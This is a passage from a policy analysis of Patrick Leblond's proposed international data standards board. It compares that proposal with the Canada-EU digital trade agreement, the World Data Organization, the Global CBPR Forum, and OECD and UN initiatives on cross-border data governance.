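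Public consultation would give outsiders some influence, but it favours groups with the time and money to respond. Maziar Peihani, whom Leblond cites, found that the Basel Committee had become more accountable but could do more to involve consumers and others outside the financial industry. A data board would face the same problem, because technology companies could respond more easily than the people whose data they hold.

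### From four founders to Canada and the EU

Leblond has changed both the likely members of the area and the way to create it.

| Date | Members | Route |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Canada, the EU, Japan and the United States | A single data area outside trade agreements |
| 2021 | Any country that adopts and enforces the standards | A board modelled on the financial standard-setters |
| November 2023 | Possibly the United States and partners such as Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea | An "International Digital Standards Board" for a "single digital area" |
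| August 2025 | Canada and the EU, with others joining later | A Canada-EU digital trade agreement |

Leblond gave the 2023 list in his essay on the American reversal at the WTO. The Democrats lost the White House a year later, so his minimum condition for American membership was not met.

In the same essay, he explained why governments had signed so many overlapping digital agreements, which he called a "noodle bowl", a term he borrowed from Stephanie Honey. Some, such as New Zealand and Singapore, wanted to make their economies digital leaders and shape the rules early. Others, such as Canada and Japan, were mainly reacting to larger powers. He expected the growing confusion to increase pressure for common rules. That may happen, but a government that signs agreements to influence the rules will join a board only if it expects to have influence there too.

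By 2025, Leblond and Camilleri wanted the Canada-EU agreement to "form the basis" of the single area. They cited Leblond's 2024 CIGI essay, *Trade Agreements and Data Governance*, for the idea of building such an area among like-minded partners. They proposed joint committees to run the agreement. The committees would develop standards, publish an annual report and meet regularly, perhaps every quarter. Leblond and Camilleri did not mention a standards board, country assessments or suspension.

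This is a large change from 2021, when Leblond proposed a solution outside trade agreements, partly because the Canadian government had asked for advice on a trade agreement. The committees could also be a first step towards a board. But Leblond and Camilleri wrote that Canada needed to move closer to the EU's approach for the agreement to succeed. In terms of the data trilemma, that looks more like adopting another jurisdiction's standards than writing common ones.

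### The agreement Canada and the EU reached

Canada and the EU negotiated a digital trade agreement from 5 March to 30 October 2026, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement*. The European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026) puts trade in digitally delivered services between the two at €19.8 billion in 2025. The agreement is not yet in force. Lawyers still have to review the text, and the EU has to translate it before the Council and the European Parliament can consider it.

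The governments have not released the text. Geist (2026), in *Canada’s First Digital Trade Agreement*, expects it to follow the EU's agreement with Singapore, which took effect in February 2026. That agreement commits both sides to allowing data flows and bans data localisation requirements, but does not apply to information that governments hold. It also covers matters such as electronic contracts, spam and customs duties.

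The EU's negotiating instructions ruled out bargaining over its personal data protection rules, so Canada will probably still depend on the EU's adequacy decision. The Commission says the agreement prevents "unjustified" restrictions on data flows, and Canada says it can still regulate privacy, cybersecurity and national security. Without common standards, the EU and Canada could disagree about which restrictions are justified, as members of earlier trade agreements could.

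The choice of the EU as the first partner has critics in Canada. Canada turned towards Europe after its trade talks with the United States collapsed. In *Elbows Up With Europe Too*, Geist (2026) warns that Canada may be exchanging American pressure on its digital policies for European pressure. The Centre for Canadian Innovation and Competitiveness also urged caution in its *Comments to Global Affairs Canada Regarding a Possible Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement* (2025), and recommended that industry lead the work on making systems compatible.

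*Code Before Clause* (2025), a paper in the Balsillie Papers series, called for a pause in the talks until Canada had passed its own digital sovereignty law. The law would give Canadian negotiators a clearer position, but the more distinctive it was, the harder it would be to fit into a single data area. Canada would therefore have to design it with its future partners in mind.

Leblond's plan also depends on the agreement growing beyond two members. In their *Joint Statement* (2026), Canadian and European Union leaders announced an "Alliance for the Future" and said their cooperation would complement relationships with like-minded partners. In *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*, Scott (2026) reports an ambition to extend such ties to Brazil, Japan and South Korea, but warns that shared standards may be hard to put into domestic law.

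The EU signed a digital trade agreement with South Korea in June 2026. Separate agreements with the EU do not make Canada and South Korea accept each other's data protections. To be part of a single data area, the two countries would still have to agree to accept them or let a shared body decide.

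## What have other policy analysts proposed or objected, and what has been built?

Few analysts have responded directly to Leblond's board. The clearest published response comes from Michel Girard, a former vice-president of the Standards Council of Canada. In *Data Standards Task Force for Digital Cooperation* (2020), he cites the board as one way for countries with similar values to form an alliance, without criticising it. Girard wants the same kind of area, which he calls a "single data zone", but would have a different body write its rules. Most other rival designs came from people working independently of Leblond.

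### Objections from a 2020 panel

Leblond got some replies in September 2020, on a panel for Canadian civil servants in the Canada School of Public Service's *The New Economy Series* (2020). He suggested that like-minded countries agree on data standards as they had on financial ones, though he did not name the board.

Blayne Haggart, a political scientist at Brock University, thought data could be governed, since governments already regulate something "as weird and abstract as money and banking". But he wanted each country to experiment first, because nobody yet understood the subject well enough to settle on rules. Countries could then agree on a bare minimum, an approach the economist Dani Rodrik calls "thin globalization". Haggart pointed to intellectual property, where the treaties of the 1800s set a minimum and the WTO's 1995 agreement imposed much more.

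An agreement only on minimum standards would not serve Leblond's purpose well, because countries with stricter laws would still have a reason to restrict transfers to the rest. It might be enough for data that raises few concerns, such as readings from factory machines, and Leblond acknowledged on the panel that different kinds of data might need different standards.

Mark Schaan, the government official who chaired the discussion, worried that even if the well-behaved countries agreed among themselves, their data could still flow to countries outside the agreement. He wondered whether the group would amount to a "non-peeing section of the pool". Leblond replied that other governments were setting rules anyway and that Canada had to choose between making rules and accepting those made by others. This is a fair point about Canada's interests, but it doesn't address the concern about data leaving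 the group.

The single data area would need a common rule for passing data on to non-members. That could be harder to agree on than the rules for members, because members have different commitments to non-member countries. In an area of Canada and the EU, for example, European data would reach Canada freely, but CUSMA limits Canada's power to stop a company from passing it to the United States.

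Aaronson, who had proposed the single data area with Leblond a year earlier, was the most doubtful speaker. She saw no consensus on data "at all", and thought that countries such as Senegal needed to learn how to govern data before they negotiated over it. She still considered trade agreements the wrong place for data rules, but said she could not name the right one.

Leblond's plan requires agreement only among the members, not a worldwide consensus. But two of the four founders that he and Aaronson had named, the EU and the United States, could not agree. In July 2020, the EU's highest court struck down the Privacy Shield, the arrangement that let American companies receive Europeans' personal data.

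### Should engineers write the standards?

Another panellist, the software executive Neil Desai, said companies were already governing data through decisions in their code. Girard proposed his task force out of a similar concern. He would model it on the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers who write the technical rules that let different networks exchange data.

The task force would write two kinds of standards. Governance standards would cover matters such as privacy, ownership and where data may be stored. Interoperability standards would let one organisation's systems use another's data. Hospitals in several countries that wanted to pool heart monitor readings, for example, would need standards for describing the monitors, grading the quality of the readings, giving researchers' software access to the readings, and checking that the resulting algorithms met legal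 and ethical rules.

Girard's best argument is that traditional standards bodies are too slow for data. He writes that they take two to three years to develop a standard and review it every five years. He wants standards to be updated continuously by the people who write them. Those people would sit on committees drawn from governments, industry, civil society and universities, because he thinks regulators cannot keep up with the technology. In a longer CIGI paper, *Standards for digital cooperation*, he adds that regulators need such standards to rein in the largest technology companies.

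Leblond would put regulators in charge, and he has a better case than Girard on enforcement. Internet protocols spread largely because a computer that ignores them cannot connect. But a company that ignores a standard on consent can still use the data, and may make more money from it, so someone with legal powers has to stop it. Girard's brief provides for no penalties.

But Leblond's regulators would need a group like Girard's engineers. Even if the board required companies to respect a patient's refusal to share her records, hospital systems in Canada and Japan would need a common way to record the refusal and pass it on.

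Girard also suggested launching the task force through CUSMA, the CPTPP or Canada's trade agreement with the EU, five years before Leblond came to favour a similar approach.

### Giving the job to the WTO, the IMF or the United Nations

A new body takes years to establish, so some Canadians preferred to extend the mandate of an existing one. The economist Dan Ciuriak proposed the WTO, and Jim Balsillie, the technology executive who founded CIGI, proposed the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Both have nearly worldwide membership. The WTO also has a system for settling disputes, and the IMF has long experience of reviewing its members' policies.

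Leblond and Aaronson objected that these bodies lacked the expertise to set data standards, but this matters less for monitoring. In finance, the IMF already assesses countries against standards that the Basel Committee and IOSCO wrote. It could do the same for data if another body supplied the standards and it hired people who understood them. On the WTO, Haggart told the 2020 panel that Ciuriak himself did not consider data "treaty ready".

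The United Nations has the strongest claim to represent everyone. MacFeely, Me and colleagues call it "uniquely positioned" to host an international framework, and stress that data are personal and social as well as commercial. *The Future of Data Governance for Development* (Bovarini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a student report from the Geneva Graduate Institute, points out that agreements among smaller groups leave many UN members out of any process. A single data area would also leave many of them out, at least at first.

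Girard answered in 2020 that there was no consensus for a UN framework. A UN panel led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma had recognised the lack of global data standards but not recommended a new body to write them. Girard blamed this partly on rivalry between the United States and China and on American withdrawal from international standards work.

UN members have since agreed to discuss data governance, and in 2024 they created a working group on it under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body that supports the group, lists participants beyond governments, including Lawyers Hub Africa, the engineers' association IEEE and the European Commission. According to UNCTAD's *Overview of data principles* (2025), the group may propose recommendations on basic principles, compatibility between data systems, sharing the benefits of data, and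 trusted data flows.

The UN group's wider membership makes a difference in the third area. Leblond's board would help poorer countries apply its standards, whereas the UN group is also discussing who profits from those countries' data. But the group can only make recommendations, so Girard's judgement about a UN body with power to set rules still holds.

### The World Data Organization

Two proposals for a "World Data Organization" appeared years before anyone founded one. GZERO Media's *why we need a world data organization now* called on the world's democracies to build a body with a secretariat and a way to settle disputes. It suggested that China might join later to reach Western consumers. The plan is close to Leblond's, since both start with like-minded countries and use access to attract others.

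Wang Huiyao, founder of the Beijing think tank Centre for China and Globalisation, wanted all countries to be included from the start. In his 2022 South China Morning Post article, *A World Data Organisation needed to avoid rules-based disorder*, he proposed a body that would set rules and handle disputes. Countries would remain free to manage the social and security effects of technology in their own way, while the organisation would keep barriers low and regulatory systems compatible. His best argument is that rival blocs make data rules more political and confrontation more likely. He admitted that consensus would be "hugely challenging", and he did not explain how the organisation would rule on a conflict between, for example, China's security laws and Europe's privacy laws.

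A World Data Organization now exists, but it is a different kind of body, a non-governmental association that opened in Beijing on 30 March 2026. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, reports in *World Data Organization Launches in Beijing as “WTO for Data”* that it had more than 200 members from over 40 countries at its launch, nearly 70 per cent of them businesses. Its charter includes research, training, certification and a collection of the world's data rules. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that it cannot pass binding standards for data transfers, though it might become an alternative to EU adequacy decisions.

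The organisation has since set up a committee on shipping and trade, with seven working groups, according to Hu and Zhao (2026) in *世界数据组织航运贸易数字化专业委员会成立*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The committee wants countries to recognise one another's electronic trade documents. Hu and Zhao put the organisation's membership at "more than a hundred", without explaining why this is well below the launch figure. By November the organisation had five branches, including one for data cooperation between China and Southeast Asia, according to Gao (2026) in *世界数据组织与DONA基金会签署合作谅解备忘录*.

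The organisation's independence from the Chinese government is doubtful. Its secretary-general used to chair China Mobile, a state-owned company, and it held its first international forum jointly with China's internet regulator.

Nigel Cory, a trade consultant, said in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026) that the Chinese data forum could build coalitions and shape the agenda in China's favour. He also thought it might come to nothing, like an earlier Chinese initiative on data flows. The immediate significance for Leblond's proposal is that developing countries looking for a forum on data can now join a Chinese one, while the board he proposed does not exist.

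### Making different rules work together

Three years earlier, Cory had made the main case against new global bodies in the ITIF paper on how the G7 could use "data free flow with trust". He called such bodies idealist, citing Fay's Digital Stability Board and Wang's organisation. He argued that governments disagree about so many digital subjects that a broad organisation would produce either nothing or a "lowest common denominator set by China".

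Cory did not discuss Leblond's board, but part of his argument supports it. Both men want a small group of willing countries to begin and others to follow. They differ on what those countries should agree to. Cory considers a common privacy law unrealistic because countries have different legal systems and values. He wants tools that let companies move data between countries with different laws.

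Two of these tools already exist in too many versions:

- Many companies promise in standard contracts to protect the data they send abroad. Cory counted at least 20 sets of model clauses, covering transfers from 71 countries. Contracts that once ran to a few dozen pages now run to hundreds. He would have regulators agree on core clauses that several countries accept.
- Some 74 countries can list foreign jurisdictions whose protection they consider good enough. Cory would have them use the same criteria and accept one another's assessments. If Japan had assessed Brazil, for instance, Canada would not have to repeat the work.

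The advantage of Cory's plan is that countries could start without rewriting their privacy laws. But under the second tool, if Canada relied on Japan's assessment of Brazil and Japan had been careless, Canadians' data would be at risk too. The countries would therefore want somebody to check that everyone applied the criteria properly, which is much of what Leblond's board would do. Leblond also accepts "equivalent" standards, not just common ones, so the two plans are more similar than Cory's attack on new institutions suggests.

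Cory and Leblond disagree more about Europe. Cory described the EU's efforts to align the world's privacy laws with the GDPR as "fundamentally flawed and untenable", while Leblond and Camilleri want Canada to move closer to the EU.

### Leaving more to national regulators

Gregory Shaffer, the law professor who described the three competing models of data governance, thinks trade law should defer to national regulation and help regulators learn from one another. The best reason for this is that when nobody knows which rules will work, it is safer for countries to try several than for all of them to make the same mistake. Haggart argues for experiments for the same reason.

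Leblond could accept the idea that regulators should learn from one another, since his board would bring them together regularly. Deference to national rules is harder for him to accept, because it leaves each country free to block data. Equivalent standards are a partial compromise. For example, the board could require every country to let people refuse the reuse of their data, but let each country decide how. Countries could then compare methods, but they could no longer test what happens without that right.

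A further objection is that governments restrict data for reasons that have little to do with privacy. Rangel and colleagues mention taxing the digital economy and keeping AI markets competitive. Data protection authorities would run Leblond's board, but they are not usually responsible for either. Arner (2023), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes governments trying to extend their sovereignty over digital technology. His examples include a Franco-German project to link European cloud providers and a Chinese order for public institutions to remove foreign software and hardware within three years. A government that wants its own cloud industry may keep restricting data even if its neighbour's privacy law is as good as its own.

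This affects the choice of members more than the design of the board. Leblond needs members that restrict data mainly because they distrust how other countries protect it. Europe is a less certain partner than its privacy law alone would suggest, because it also has ambitions for its own technology.

### What exists in 2026

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Forum is the closest thing to a working club. Its system grew out of one in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes China and Russia. Wang wrote that the founders left the APEC system to exclude those two countries, while Cory says they left because China and Russia were set on undermining it. The new system officially started in June 2025, and by April 2026 the Forum had thirteen members, including Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore and Taiwan.

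The system certifies companies. A company applies to an approved outside body, called an accountability agent, which checks its privacy practices against requirements that the member governments have agreed on. If the company later breaks the rules, a national privacy regulator can act against it under that country's law.

Leblond's board would assess countries rather than companies. The difference matters in practice because a certificate helps a company move data only where national law accepts it, and because a company cannot promise that its government will not demand the data. In 2026 Cory was still asking the US Congress to recognise the certificates as a basis for transfers. Cory wants separate talks on government demands for data, whereas Leblond told the 2020 panel that national security was part of what he meant by trust.

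The EU remains outside. A Center for Information Policy Leadership study cited by ITIF found a 61 per cent overlap between the GDPR's requirements and those of the older APEC system. Cory notes that some of the differences are procedural, such as the GDPR's requirement to publish a data protection officer's contact details. In 2023, European officials complained that few companies had signed up. Canada therefore belongs to a Pacific system that certifies companies and also depends on a European assessment of its law. Leblond's single data area is meant to replace such separate arrangements.

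In 2023, the G7 endorsed a secretariat at the OECD for its work on data free flow with trust. The G7's priorities were data localisation, cooperation between regulators, government access to data, and data sharing in fields such as health. According to ITIF, the secretariat was reportedly to follow the model of the Financial Stability Board, which would make it closer to Fay's idea than to Leblond's. In *Realizing Data Free Flow with Trust*, Tan (2025) similarly advised the G7 to build on existing regional frameworks.

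OECD members had already agreed in December 2022 to reject government access to personal data that is "unconstrained, unreasonable, arbitrary or disproportionate". Cory proposed that the OECD publish a report on how each country's laws met these principles. The report would resemble the country assessments that Leblond wants, but without the threat of suspension. In 2026, Cory was still calling for checklists and certification criteria to put the principles into practice.

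| Body | Members | Standards | Monitoring | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leblond's board (proposed) | Countries that adopt and enforce its standards | Common or equivalent rules for all kinds of data | Published assessments of countries | Warning, suspension, exclusion |
| Global CBPR Forum | Thirteen, without the EU | Privacy requirements for companies | Outside bodies certify companies | National regulators can penalise companies |
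| OECD work on data free flow with trust | OECD governments, with G7 backing | Non-binding principles | Research and policy analysis | None |
| UN working group | Governments, companies, civil society and technical experts | May recommend principles | None | None |
| World Data Organization | Mostly businesses | No binding rules | Plans to offer certification | None announced |

None of the four existing bodies promises that a country applying its standards can exchange data freely with every other member, which is what would make Leblond's board worth joining. The Global CBPR Forum also covers only personal data, while the World Data Organization's shipping committee is working on electronic trade documents, the kind of business data that Leblond wants his single data area to cover.
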